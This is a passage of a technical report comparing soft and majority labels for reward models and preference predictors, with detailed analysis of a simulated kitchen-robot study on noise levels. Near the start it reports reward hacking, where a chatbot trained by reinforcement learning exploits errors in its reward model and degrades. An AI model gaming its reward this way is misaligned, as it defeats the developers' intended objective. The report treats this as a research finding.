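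Preference data show a similar pattern. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair, using either the vote shares or the majority label. For a three-billion-parameter model, neither was consistently more accurate. When the model was trained on the MultiPref dataset, majority labels gave higher accuracy than vote shares on the RewardBench benchmark (75.9% versus 71.7%) but lower accuracy on the PPE-P benchmark (57.1% versus 59.3%).

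Training on shares mostly produced better probabilities than training on majority labels. With the PersonalLLM dataset, the two models had almost the same accuracy on PPE-P, 59.2% for shares and 59.5% for majority labels, but their log losses were 0.73 and 1.25. Always predicting 50% would have given a log loss of 0.69, so the majority-label model was far too confident.

Fang and colleagues then used the scores to improve a chatbot. The two reward models were about equally good at picking the best of several responses. But when the scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with majority-label scores soon got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. The scale of the scores may also explain some of the decline, and a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting policy might have closed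 part of the gap.

### When an accurate distribution gives worse text

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested soft labels in direct preference optimization (DPO). A language model, PaLM 2-L, stood in for human raters, and the probabilities it gave to the two responses served as the soft labels. The paper compares three versions:

- Ordinary DPO trains on whichever response has the higher probability.
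- Conservative DPO uses cross-entropy against the soft label, so it trains on the distribution in the sense used here.
- Geometric DPO multiplies the score difference inside the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label for the better response.

On a dataset of plans for everyday activities, an AI judge compared the trained models' plans with GPT-4's. Conservative DPO won 36% of these comparisons, ordinary DPO 66% and geometric DPO 72%. But conservative DPO was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the rater preferred.

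The paper's explanation is that the chatbots always produced their most probable response, which isn't necessarily a good one even when training matches people's choice shares. For example, the chatbot from the previous section started out giving the better response, A, 20% of the time. Training with the correct score difference of 1 raised A's share to only 40%, so if it always gave its most probable response, it would still produce B. Using the majority of five votes would increase the difference to 1.95 and raise A's share to 64%, so it would produce A.

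The exaggerated scores help in this example, but halving the penalty weight would have the same effect without distorting the scores. So a poor result for conservative DPO at one setting does not show that the distribution contains less useful information than single choices.

Geometric DPO instead uses the soft label more as a weight on each example than as a target. A label of 0.95 multiplies the score difference by 0.9, a label of 0.55 multiplies it by 0.1, and an even split removes the pair from training. For any label above one half, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so the model never settles at the labeled probability. These results also rely on PaLM 2-L, not human raters, for both the labels and the evaluation.

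### When the answer is not a matter of degree

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a case where single labels worked better. A process reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution. To label a step, they had a language model continue the solution from that point eight times. The soft label was the share of continuations that reached the right final answer. The single label was "correct" if at least one did.

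With three million training examples, the two kinds of label gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the examples where a second language model agreed about which step contained the error. On the remaining 1.5 million, single labels were clearly better for both finding wrong steps and choosing among complete solutions.

Their main explanation is that a step is either correct or not. If a correct step comes early in a hard problem and only three of the eight continuations succeed, its soft label is 0.375. That label reflects how hard the rest of the problem is for the model that continues it. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 0.18 when the true rate is one half.

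A majority rule would not have solved the problem. Performance fell when Zhang and colleagues required more successful continuations before calling a step correct. But part of the advantage of single labels may come from the loss function, because the team used cross-entropy for single labels and squared error for soft ones.

A distribution is a good target when it is the distribution of the thing the model should predict. For a score model of people's tastes it usually is, since the share of people who choose A determines the score difference. It is a worse target when one of two responses is a correct proof and the other is not. If seven of ten raters pick the correct proof, the 0.7 reflects how hard the proofs are to check. Preference predictors raise the same issue, because each user has a true preference that their answers only partly reveal. The next section covers the robot study that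 compared both targets for such a model.

### More pairs or more votes per pair?

Distribution targets need several votes on each pair, and each vote costs money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. A developer who can afford 1,000 votes could buy one on each of 1,000 pairs or ten on each of 100 pairs.

Ten votes per pair give a better estimate of how often the better option is chosen, but not a very precise one. If the true share is 0.731, the observed share has a standard error of 0.14, so observing 0.6 or 0.9 would not be surprising. The majority favors the better option about 93% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 73% for a single vote.

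A thousand pairs can show the effects of more features than a hundred pairs can. Suppose each response's score is a weighted sum of 200 features, such as length and politeness, and the developer wants to learn the weights. A hundred pairs cannot determine all the weights, however many people vote on them, but a thousand sufficiently varied pairs can.

The two approaches are closer when there are few features and many pairs. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) gives the theory for labelers who share the same weights but make random errors. When the errors follow the logistic curve and the model learns from every vote, the accuracy of the weights depends on the total number of judgments, so a second vote on one pair improves accuracy as much, on average, as a first vote on another.

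Majority labels discard some of this information. Once ten people have voted, most pairs have a clear winner, so only close pairs still show how strongly people feel. More votes leave fewer close pairs. With m votes per pair, training on majority labels instead of all the votes multiplies the squared error in the direction of the learned weights, which determines the ranking, by roughly √m. It also stretches the scores by roughly √m. The loss of accuracy is smaller when most pairs are close to a coin toss, because averaging the votes then helps more.

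But if people do not follow the logistic curve, or if different people follow different curves, extra votes on the same pairs hardly improve a model trained on every vote, because the mismatch between the curves remains. A model trained on majority labels still improves with more votes. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider majority labels more robust when the choice rule is unknown.

Their results are about a growing number of votes on a given set of pairs, but they can be applied to a fixed budget. The table shows how many one-vote pairs each plan is worth for learning the ranking. It ignores constant factors and holds only when there are many more pairs than features:

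| Plan | Logistic curve correct | Logistic curve wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one vote each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 pairs, ten votes each, all votes used | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 pairs, ten votes each, majority label | about 320 | about 320 |

Collecting one vote per pair never does worse than collecting repeated votes. The constant factors could narrow some of the differences, but the theory gives no reason to expect the model to learn a better ranking from repeated votes.

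Experiments on image recognition mostly support the same conclusion. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) found that with a fixed budget and cheap unlabeled images, it is best to label as many images as possible once each. Its method estimates each worker's reliability from how often their labels differ from the model's predictions, so it can find careless workers without repeated labels. The paper also proved that labeling each image once is better only when worker quality is above a threshold. Earlier work it reviews found that repeated labels help when workers are inaccurate or new examples are expensive.

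The answer can also depend on the dataset. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) varied the mix of repeated and single labels in object detection, where annotators draw boxes around objects in an image. On the TexBiG dataset, adding more labeled images soon stopped helping, so repeated labels could be useful there. On a set of chest X-rays where annotators often disagreed, performance kept rising as the labeling budget grew.

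None of these experiments used preference data, so the advantage of more pairs for reward models rests mainly on theory. That advantage also depends on the extra pairs being worth judging. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its starting set barely improved results, while carefully selected pairs did help. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited number of labels is more useful on pairs whose predicted scores are close together, although its labels came from a simulated judge rather than people.

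A developer has better reasons to buy repeated votes for a test set than for a training set, because noisy test labels obscure a model's true accuracy. In the previous section, a model with a perfect ranking scored only 73% against single votes. It would score about 93% against the majority of ten votes. The vote shares also let the developer check the model's probabilities on individual pairs.

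## What happens when a preference predictor is trained at one noise level and tested at another?

A developer can adapt a score model to a more careless group of people by shrinking its scores. A preference predictor has no such simple adjustment, because the noise in its training data affects how much each answer changes its predictions. Using their simulated kitchen robot, Narcomey and colleagues trained neural networks on users' answers at four noise levels, then tested every network at all four.

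### The users and the network

Each user had what the paper calls sub-preferences about three things: the final state of the receptacles, the number of receptacles operated and the order of sub-tasks. Every robot run had a cost for each sub-preference, and its total cost was the sum of the three, weighted equally.

A user without noise picked the run with the lower total cost, or answered "no preference" if neither was better. Noisy users followed the softmax rule, with cost as negative utility and a β of 10, 1 or 0.5. The paper describes β = 1 as a typical noise level. It does not explain how often noisy users answered "no preference", and the two-option rule does not define a probability for that answer.

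The network turned each robot run into a fixed list of numbers, attached the user's answer, and produced three sets of probabilities, one for each sub-preference. Of the 2.6 million examples, 60% were used for training, 20% for tuning the training and deciding when to stop, and 20% for testing. No pair of robot runs appeared in more than one of these parts, so a network could not do well by memorizing comparisons.

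### Three training targets

The researchers tried three kinds of target. Suppose a user wants the cupboards closed.

The single target here is the user's true preference, "closed", rather than one observed choice, which was the target in the previous section. This target is correct no matter how badly the user answers.

The clean distribution target is the share of each true preference among users with the same comparisons and the same noise-free answers. In the group from the first section, three users want the cupboards closed and one has no preference, so the target is 75% "closed" and 25% "no preference".

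For the noisy distribution target, the researchers match the examples after adding noise. The user with no preference might make a mistake on one comparison and drop out of the group, while two users who want the cupboards open might make mistakes that bring them into it. The group would then have three users who want the cupboards closed and two who want them open.

| Target for the same user | Closed | Open | No preference |
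|---|---|---|---|
| True preference | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean distribution | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Noisy distribution | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the training data are noisy, the network takes the noisy answers as input, whichever of the three targets it learns from. All three targets require the users' true preferences, which a simulation supplies. The clean distribution also requires the answers people would have given without mistakes, which nobody can observe in real life. Narcomey and colleagues give this as their reason for trying the noisy version.

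### The baseline and the measures

The researchers compared the networks with a baseline that involves no learning and assumes the user is perfectly rational. It finds all the preferences in the dataset that fit the user's ten answers exactly and picks one at random, so a single mistaken answer rules out the user's true preference.

The main measure is exact-match accuracy, which the paper calls the true positive rate. This is a demanding test because a prediction counts as correct only if all three sub-preferences are right. If a network is equally good at the three sub-preferences and its errors are independent, an exact-match accuracy of 0.17 means it gets each one right about 55% of the time.

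The second measure, the accepted output rate, is more lenient. It counts a prediction as acceptable if a user with the predicted preference would have given the same ten noise-free answers. Predicting "no preference" for the user above would be wrong on the first measure but could be acceptable on the second.

### Results with the true preference as the target

These are the exact-match accuracies that Narcomey and colleagues report for the baseline and for the networks trained on true preferences:

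| Training data | Test: no noise | Test: β = 10 | Test: β = 1 | Test: β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| No noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| β = 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The baseline does best when users make no mistakes. Even then, it is wrong 10% of the time, because some users' ten answers fit more than one preference. Its accuracy falls to 0.53 at β = 10 and is very low at β = 1. The paper does not say what the baseline does when no preference fits all ten answers, which probably happens often at the higher noise levels.

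The baseline's accepted output rate also gives a rough idea of how noisy the users were. It falls from 1.00 on clean tests to 0.59 at β = 10. A preference that fits ten answers including a slip cannot also fit the ten slip-free answers, so about 59% of these users must have made no slips. That implies roughly one slip per twenty answers.

This is far more than the one error in 22,000 that β = 10 produces when the utility gap is 1. Many of the kitchen comparisons must have had much smaller gaps, or the noise may have turned "no preference" answers into choices. A gap of 0.3 in every comparison would produce about the observed rate. So even β = 10, the mildest noise in the experiment, was not negligible.

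On clean answers, the network trained without noise has an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.90 for the baseline. Ambiguity explains only part of its errors. Its accepted output rate is 0.77, so for 23% of users it predicts a preference that contradicts the answers it was given. However, it beats the baseline on all the noisy tests.

Training at β = 10 improves accuracy by 0.05 or 0.06 on each of the noisy tests and does not reduce it on the clean test. Training at β = 1 is much worse, with an accuracy of only 0.17 even when the test users make no mistakes.

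### Matching the noise level did not help much

The paper concludes that networks trained without noise tend to generalize poorly to noisy answers, and that a little training noise helps. The table fits this conclusion, but it also shows that noise mismatch was not the main problem, because the network trained at the same β as the test was not always the best.

On the β = 1 test, the network trained at β = 10 scores 0.21, the network trained without noise scores 0.16, and the matched network, trained at the same β as the test, scores 0.14. The order is the same on the β = 0.5 test, with scores of 0.17, 0.12 and 0.11. With enough data and successful training, the matched network should have scored highest. The next section covers why it did not.

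Narcomey and colleagues also report that networks trained and tested at the same noise level did at least as well as the baseline whenever there was noise. This is true, but at β = 1, the noise level the paper calls typical, the baseline is right for only 7% of users and the best of the paper's eleven networks is right for 22%.

### Results with distribution targets

The other seven networks learned from distributions:

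| Training data | Target | Test: no noise | Test: β = 10 | Test: β = 1 | Test: β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Clean | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| β = 10 | Clean | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| β = 10 | Noisy | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| β = 1 | Clean | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| β = 1 | Noisy | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.5 | Clean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| β = 0.5 | Noisy | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

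With noise-free training data, clean distributions had a small advantage over true preferences, such as 0.72 against 0.68 on the clean test. With noisy training data, the two gave almost the same results, which surprised the researchers because they had expected distributions to work better.

The paper also says that noisy targets outperform clean ones when training noise is high, but this does not hold on every test. For networks trained at β = 1, noisy targets do better on the cleaner tests, scoring 0.26 and 0.25 against 0.17 for clean targets. Both score 0.13 on the equally noisy test, and noisy targets do slightly worse on the β = 0.5 test, at 0.10 against 0.12. For networks trained at β = 0.5, noisy targets do better on every test, though by only 0.01 on the equally noisy one.

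The benefit of a little training noise also depends on the target. It appears with true preferences and clean distributions, but the network trained at β = 10 on noisy distributions does worse on all four tests than either network trained without noise. This exception is serious because a developer working with real people could not use the clean distributions.

### How much weight the table can bear

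Each test used about 525,000 examples, so the random choice of test users should matter very little. Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because the paper reports only one run for each combination of training noise and target. An unlucky run would lower a whole row of the table.

A comparison in the table suggests how large such effects could be. For networks that read the same noisy answers, the true preference and the noisy distribution give the same average loss, by the argument in the previous section. Yet at β = 10 the networks trained with them score 0.65 and 0.53 on the matched test. The difference must come from something else about the training, such as its settings, the weights on the three sub-preferences, or luck.

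The gains from training at β = 10 are only 0.02 to 0.06, so they could have a similar cause. The collapse at β = 1 is much larger and occurs with all three targets, which makes it the more reliable finding, at least for this network and training procedure.

Both measures also depend only on the network's final prediction, not its confidence. The paper reports no log loss on the test data. Distribution targets may have produced better probabilities, as they did in several experiments in the previous section, without making more predictions correct.

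Finally, all the users were simulated and answered a fixed set of comparisons about one table-setting task. The simulated users in a given test all had the same β and followed the softmax rule exactly. Narcomey and colleagues list the small range of preferences and the lack of human feedback among the limitations of their work.

### Other experiments that change the noise level

The kitchen study seems to have no published replication, and there seems to be no other experiment on preferences that combines several training noise levels with several test noise levels. Most studies vary only the training noise or only the test noise. For example, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupt the training labels of reward models and test the models on clean data.

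Conversely, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noise-free simulated users and varied the noise at test time. In each of five rounds, the model acted as a flight-booking assistant: it was shown three flights, recommended one, and was then told which one the user had chosen. The 624 possible users differed in their preferences for departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

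One version of the model was trained to recommend the flight the user chose. Another was trained to copy the guesses of a program that updates by Bayes' rule and, much like the kitchen baseline, treats every choice as exact. After five rounds with noise-free users, the program was right 81% of the time. Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, reached 76% when trained on the program's guesses and 61% when trained on users' choices.

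When Qiu and colleagues then made users pick a worse flight in 10% to 60% of choices, the model that had copied the program did better than the program itself. The same reversal occurred in the kitchen study, where the baseline was best with perfect users but the networks were better with noisy ones. The flight result is better supported, because the researchers trained each model three times and the variation was too small to see on their chart. However, their noise did not depend on the utility gap. All the models in this test had also learned from noise-free users, so the experiment cannot show whether some training noise would have helped.

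In a separate test, the researchers kept users' choices accurate and put the noise in the targets. Of the recommendations the model learned to copy, 40% were wrong flights picked at random. Final accuracy was only 45%, compared with 61% for correct targets and 37% before training. The program's guesses were wrong about as often as these noisy targets, but they made much better targets because they were sensible given what the program had seen so far.

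Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on 500 real people, who first stated their preferences and then chose flights. Only about 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences, compared with 33% for random choice. The models trained on the program's guesses still improved from round to round, and they predicted people's choices better than the program did. Some of the mismatch may come from people describing their preferences inaccurately, so 40% is not a reliable estimate of how often they chose against their actual preferences.

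*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of model after making one or three of a user's five choices random. One random choice made no significant difference to the models' agreement with the Bayesian program, but three lowered it. Random choices can also mislead the program, so a model that makes the same mistakes as the program would score well on this measure without serving the user.

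*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) combines the two kinds of model in this report. Its model reads a user's answers, then scores responses for that user. With 25% of those answers flipped at test time, the model still beat earlier methods. With 50% flipped, the answers carried no information about the user, and the model did no better than an ordinary reward model. Reading more answers per user improved accuracy even when many of them were wrong.

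The closest thing to a second full grid is in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trained small language-model networks on linear regression rather than preference prediction. The network reads pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function and predicts the output for a new input. The researchers added random noise to the outputs, with a standard deviation of up to 1, and varied it separately in training and testing.

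Training noise made little difference when the test noise was below 0.5. Above that, networks trained with more noise clearly beat those trained with little or none. Unlike in the kitchen study, the highest training noise did not obviously harm the larger networks, even on clean tests. Only the smallest network became noticeably worse.

The two results may be compatible, because the regression noise was mild. The function's outputs had a standard deviation of about 4.5, so even the strongest noise had only a twentieth of the outputs' variance. The regression grid supports the idea that a little training noise can help, but it does not include the noise levels at which the kitchen networks failed.

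## Why does a little training noise help a preference predictor and a lot hurt?

In the kitchen study, networks trained with a little noise (β = 10) mostly handled noisy users better than networks trained without noise, while networks trained with heavy noise (β = 1 or 0.5) did badly on every test. Probability theory explains part of this pattern. A little noise gives the network examples of contradictory answers, but heavy noise leaves so little information in each answer that the network has trouble learning to use the answers at all. The theory also implies that a network should do best when it is trained at the test users' own β, which did not happen at β = 1 or 0.5.

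### What the predictor learns

Take all the training examples that share the same comparisons and the same answers. They look identical to the network, so it must give the same output for each. If 60% of these users want the cupboards closed, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives "closed" a probability of 0.6. With ample data, these shares are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives:

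P(preference | answers) ∝ P(preference) × P(answer 1 | preference) × … × P(answer 10 | preference)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a preference given the answers. The first factor on the right is the prior, how common the preference is in the training data. The other factors come from the softmax rule at the training β. The noise level of the training users therefore affects how the network weighs every answer, although nobody enters it as a setting.

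*Learning to Infer* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks of this kind, states that a real network's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the network's output. This average covers only the situations the network trained on, so a small average doesn't guarantee accurate output for people with a different β.

If the test users have the same β and the same mix of preferences as the training users, a predictor that minimizes average log loss on the training distribution also has the lowest possible average log loss on the test users. Gnansambandam and Chan (2020) prove the general version in one line in *One Size Fits All*. By definition, a predictor that minimizes average loss on the test distribution cannot have a higher average loss there than one that minimizes it on another distribution.

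This result describes the best possible network. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) notes that a network must be flexible enough to represent the posterior, and reports no known theorem that guarantees a close match in practice. Results from simple cases are encouraging. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), networks learned linear regression from noisy examples, and their predictions best matched the Bayesian answer for the noise level they had trained on.

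### A wrong β can change the inferred preference

Suppose a user answers three comparisons and could have either of two preferences. The table gives the utility gap between the option the user picked and the other option, under each preference:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Preference 2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

If preference 1 is the true one, the user got two easy comparisons right and made a mistake on the third. If preference 2 is the true one, the user made no mistakes but hardly cared about any of the comparisons.

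The log-likelihood of a preference is the sum of the logarithms of the three choice probabilities. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| β | Log-likelihood of preference 1 | Log-likelihood of preference 2 | Probability of preference 1, if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.00 | −0.38 | 0.007% |
| 1 | −1.57 | −1.79 | 56% |
| 0.5 | −1.60 | −1.93 | 58% |

Preference 2 is almost certain at β = 10, but preference 1 is more likely at β = 0.5. The more likely preference changes at a β of about 1.34.

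When β is high, an answer that agrees with a preference by a clear margin has a log-likelihood near zero, while an answer that contradicts it lowers the total by about β times the gap. A single contradiction can therefore outweigh any number of agreements. When β is low, each answer contributes roughly −0.69 plus half of β times its signed gap. The total depends mainly on the sum of the signed gaps, which is 3 for preference 1 and 0.6 for preference 2, so two strong agreements can offset one contradiction.

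A single multiplier can correct a score model trained at the wrong β, but not a preference predictor. Stretching or shrinking the predictor's output cannot raise a probability from 0.007% to above 50%, because that would require reversing the order of the two preferences.

### Why training without noise fails on noisy answers

A user who never makes mistakes cannot give ten answers that together rule out every possible preference, so clean training data contain no such sets. Bayes' rule gives no posterior for them either, because every preference has a likelihood of zero and the formula divides zero by zero. With no training examples to determine it, the network's output for these sets depends on the network's design and on what it learned from similar-looking answers.

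Statisticians have studied this problem in amortized inference, where a network trains once on simulated data and then estimates the posterior for any new data almost instantly. A preference predictor trained on simulated users is an example. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this method, warns that when real data differ from the simulations, the network's output can deviate from the Bayesian posterior and may not correspond to any coherent use of the evidence. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared such networks with a slower standard method that computes the posterior separately for each dataset. The two agreed closely when the simulations were right but differed considerably when they were wrong.

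A slip can also cause an error without producing a contradiction, because the altered answers may fit another preference perfectly. A network trained on clean answers will then confidently infer the wrong preference, as would an exact calculation that assumed no noise.

*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) shows this second kind of failure in a simple case. The researchers trained a network to estimate the average of a set of normally distributed numbers, then added one extreme number. The network's estimate moved by the same amount as the exact posterior average. The network had learned the posterior well, but the model behind that posterior did not account for outliers.

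A little training noise helps with both problems. At any finite β, every set of answers has some chance of occurring, so Bayes' rule always gives a posterior. The kitchen users with a β of 10 slipped about once in 20 answers. At that rate, about 40% of them slipped at least once in ten answers, so more than 600,000 of the 1.6 million training examples contained a slip. A network can learn from these many examples that one answer that conflicts with a preference does not rule it out.

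### Why heavy noise hurts

Heavy noise reduces how much an answer reveals about a preference. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose half of all users value A above B by some gap, and the other half value B above A by the same gap. If users never slipped, a single pick would give one bit. With slips, it gives less:

| β | Slips at a gap of 1 | Bits per answer | Slips at a gap of 0.3 | Bits per answer |
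|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 4.7% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.04 | 46% | 0.004 |

The columns for a gap of 0.3 are probably closer to the kitchen study, because that gap would produce about the slip rate its users had at β = 10. If every comparison had that gap, ten answers would carry at most 7.2 bits at β = 10, 0.16 bits at β = 1 and 0.04 bits at β = 0.5.

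A network that ignores the answers can do no better than predict the prior. Learning to use them can lower its average log loss by at most the information they carry, multiplied by 0.69 to convert bits to nats. For one answer with a gap of 1, the largest possible reduction is 0.69 at β = 10, 0.11 at β = 1 and 0.03 at β = 0.5. Training at low β therefore gives only a weak signal that the answers matter, and the network needs more examples to learn to use them.

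With unlimited data and perfect training, this faint signal would be enough. In the example with two kinds of user, a network trained at β = 1 would give a user who picks A a 73% chance of preferring A. That estimate is too low if the user never slips, but the network still ranks the right preference as most likely. The three-answer example shows that low training β can also cause mistakes, because a user with weak preferences may look like someone with strong preferences who slipped. Even so, the theory gives no reason to expect accuracy to collapse on clean answers just because the training answers were noisy.

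### Explaining the robot results

The networks that Narcomey and colleagues trained at β = 0.5 on true preferences and on clean distributions scored between 9% and 11% on all four tests. The tests used the same users and comparisons and differed only in the answers, so a network that ignored the answers would score the same on all four. These two networks therefore seem to have learned almost nothing from the answers.

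Lack of information in the training data cannot be the whole reason. Another network trained on the same β = 0.5 answers, with noisy distributions as targets, reached 27% on clean answers. Its target has the same best possible output as the true preference, so the answers must have contained enough information to do better than 10%. Something in the training process must have prevented the other networks from using that information.

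We can only guess at the cause. Training stopped after 60 checks in a row without a new low in validation loss, which took three passes through the data, and each check used only a random 5% of the validation examples. When the answers are so noisy that learning from them can lower the loss only slightly, early progress may be too small to show up in these checks. Narcomey and colleagues also seem to have added the noise to the dataset once, before training, so every pass repeated the same errors. A network can start to memorize these errors before it learns the weak general pattern.

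Limited training could also explain why the network trained at β = 10 beat the matched network on the β = 1 test. The β = 10 network learned from answers that were much easier to interpret. It gives contradictions too much weight for users with a β of 1, but the benefit of learning from clearer answers may outweigh that error.

Something similar happens when programs learn to play games. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, some with random disturbances in how the game moved from one state to the next. In several cases, agents trained without disturbances beat agents trained with them when both were tested on the disturbed game. Each result averaged 500 trained agents, so luck in single training runs is not a plausible explanation. However, game-playing agents collect their own training data, and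 Bono and colleagues link the effect to which situations the agents explored. A preference predictor does not explore, so the only lesson that carries over is that training under test conditions is not always the best preparation when training is limited.

#### A different mix of users

The kitchen study may also have violated the other condition for matched training to be best, which is that the training and test users have the same mix of preferences. Narcomey and colleagues write that neither user preferences nor pairs of robot runs were repeated across the training, validation and test data. Taken literally, this means every test user had a combination of sub-preferences that no training user had. The network could still predict such a user's preferences correctly, because it predicts each sub-preference separately, but the prior it learned would be misleading.

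A misleading prior does the most harm to networks trained on heavy noise, because they rely on it more. Suppose 80% of training users want the cupboards closed and 20% want them open, but the test users are evenly split. Each user answers one comparison with a gap of 1. A network trained at β = 1 will always predict "closed", because one answer changes the 4-to-1 prior odds by a factor of only 2.7. A network trained at β = 10 will always follow the answer.

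| Training β | Test: no noise | Test: β = 10 | Test: β = 1 | Test: β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.995% | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This small example reproduces two of the kitchen results: scores are flat after heavy training noise, and another network outscores the matched one at β = 1. Both networks in the example have learned their posteriors perfectly. If 80% of the test users also wanted the cupboards closed, the network trained at β = 1 would score 80% on the β = 1 test and the other network would score 73%.

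Both explanations could be right, but they lead to different predictions. If limited training is the problem, more simulated users, fresh noise in every pass and a later stopping point should make the matched network perform best. If the mix of users is the problem, longer training will not help much, but testing on new users whose preferences occurred in training should help. Both experiments would be easy to run in a simulation.

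Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence that more data alone may not be enough. They trained a flight-booking model on users' actual choices in 6,240 conversations. In theory, it should have learned to predict almost as well as the exact Bayesian program, but it fell well short, and training on more conversations did not improve it significantly.

Tsvilodub and colleagues later examined these models' internal activity and found that the model trained on users' choices held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. So a network can extract useful evidence from the answers and still fail to predict well from it, and a larger dataset may not fix that.

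The scoring method could explain a little of why the matched network scored lower. Exact-match accuracy requires all three sub-preferences to be right, but the network learns the probabilities of each one separately. Suppose the posterior is 30% for closed cupboards with snacks first, 30% for closed cupboards with dishes first, and 40% for open cupboards with snacks first. The network will predict "closed" (60%) and "snacks first" (70%), a combination with only a 30% chance of being right, although another has a 40% chance. So even a perfectly trained matched network might not have the highest exact-match accuracy. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

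#### Why two of the targets gave similar results

Networks trained on true preferences and networks trained on clean distributions score similarly, as the theory predicts. A network trained on true preferences learns how common each preference is among users who gave the noisy answers it received. A network trained on clean distributions in effect averages the preferences that fit each set of answers those users might have given without slips.

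The two results would be identical if slips were equally likely for everyone. They differ slightly for noisy-rational users, who slip more often when the gap is small. A slip therefore suggests that the user did not care much, and the clean distribution leaves out this information.

### Training over a range of noise levels

A developer who doesn't know how consistent future users will be can train on simulated users with many different βs. The network then learns a posterior that averages over the possible noise levels:

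P(preference | answers) ∝ P(preference) × average over β of [P(answer 1 | preference, β) × … × P(answer 10 | preference, β)]

The average is over whole sets of answers because each simulated user keeps the same β throughout. The network can therefore use the answers to estimate the user's consistency as well as their preference. If nine answers fit a preference well and one strongly contradicts it, very high βs become unlikely, and the contradiction counts for less.

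The three answers from the earlier example show what the average does. If half of the training users have a β of 10 and half have a β of 0.5, the network gives preference 1 a probability of 20%. These are the expected log losses on those answers for three ideal networks:

| Training users | User's β is 10 | User's β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All β = 10 | 0.0007 | 5.60 |
| All β = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
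| Half and half | 0.22 | 1.04 |

The mixed network is worse than the matched network in both columns, but it avoids the loss of 5.60. Its loss of 1.04 is still above the 0.69 that a 50:50 guess would give, because three answers are too few to reveal that the user is careless. With more answers, the mixed network could better distinguish the two kinds of user.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can come close to the best possible predictions in linear regression at each of several noise levels. The proof constructs such a network but does not show that ordinary training on preference data would find it.

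#### Evidence from image denoising

Gnansambandam and Chan tested the idea on networks that remove noise from photographs. They divided the noise range into ten equal bands and compared one network for all the bands with ten specialists, each trained on one band. They measured image quality in decibels, where higher is better, and varied the share of training examples that came from the cleanest band:

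| Training data | Quality in the cleanest band | Quality in the noisiest band |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 38.04 | 23.84 |
| One network, 10% of examples from the cleanest band | 37.24 | 23.84 |
| One network, 33% from the cleanest band | 37.64 | 23.80 |
| One network, 81% from the cleanest band | 37.86 | 23.70 |

Spreading the examples evenly lowered performance by 0.8 decibels on the cleanest images and didn't lower it on the noisiest. Moving most of the examples to the cleanest band made the losses much more even. Gnansambandam and Chan explain that a network can learn to handle heavy noise from fewer examples. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (2023) reports the same imbalance. Its evenly trained network did worse on cleaner images because it tended to smooth away too much detail.

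If preference predictors behave the same way, a developer should simulate mostly careful users and a smaller number of careless ones. The information figures also support this, since careful users provide most of the signal about how answers relate to preferences. But nobody seems to have tested this on preferences.

#### Evidence from models of human choice

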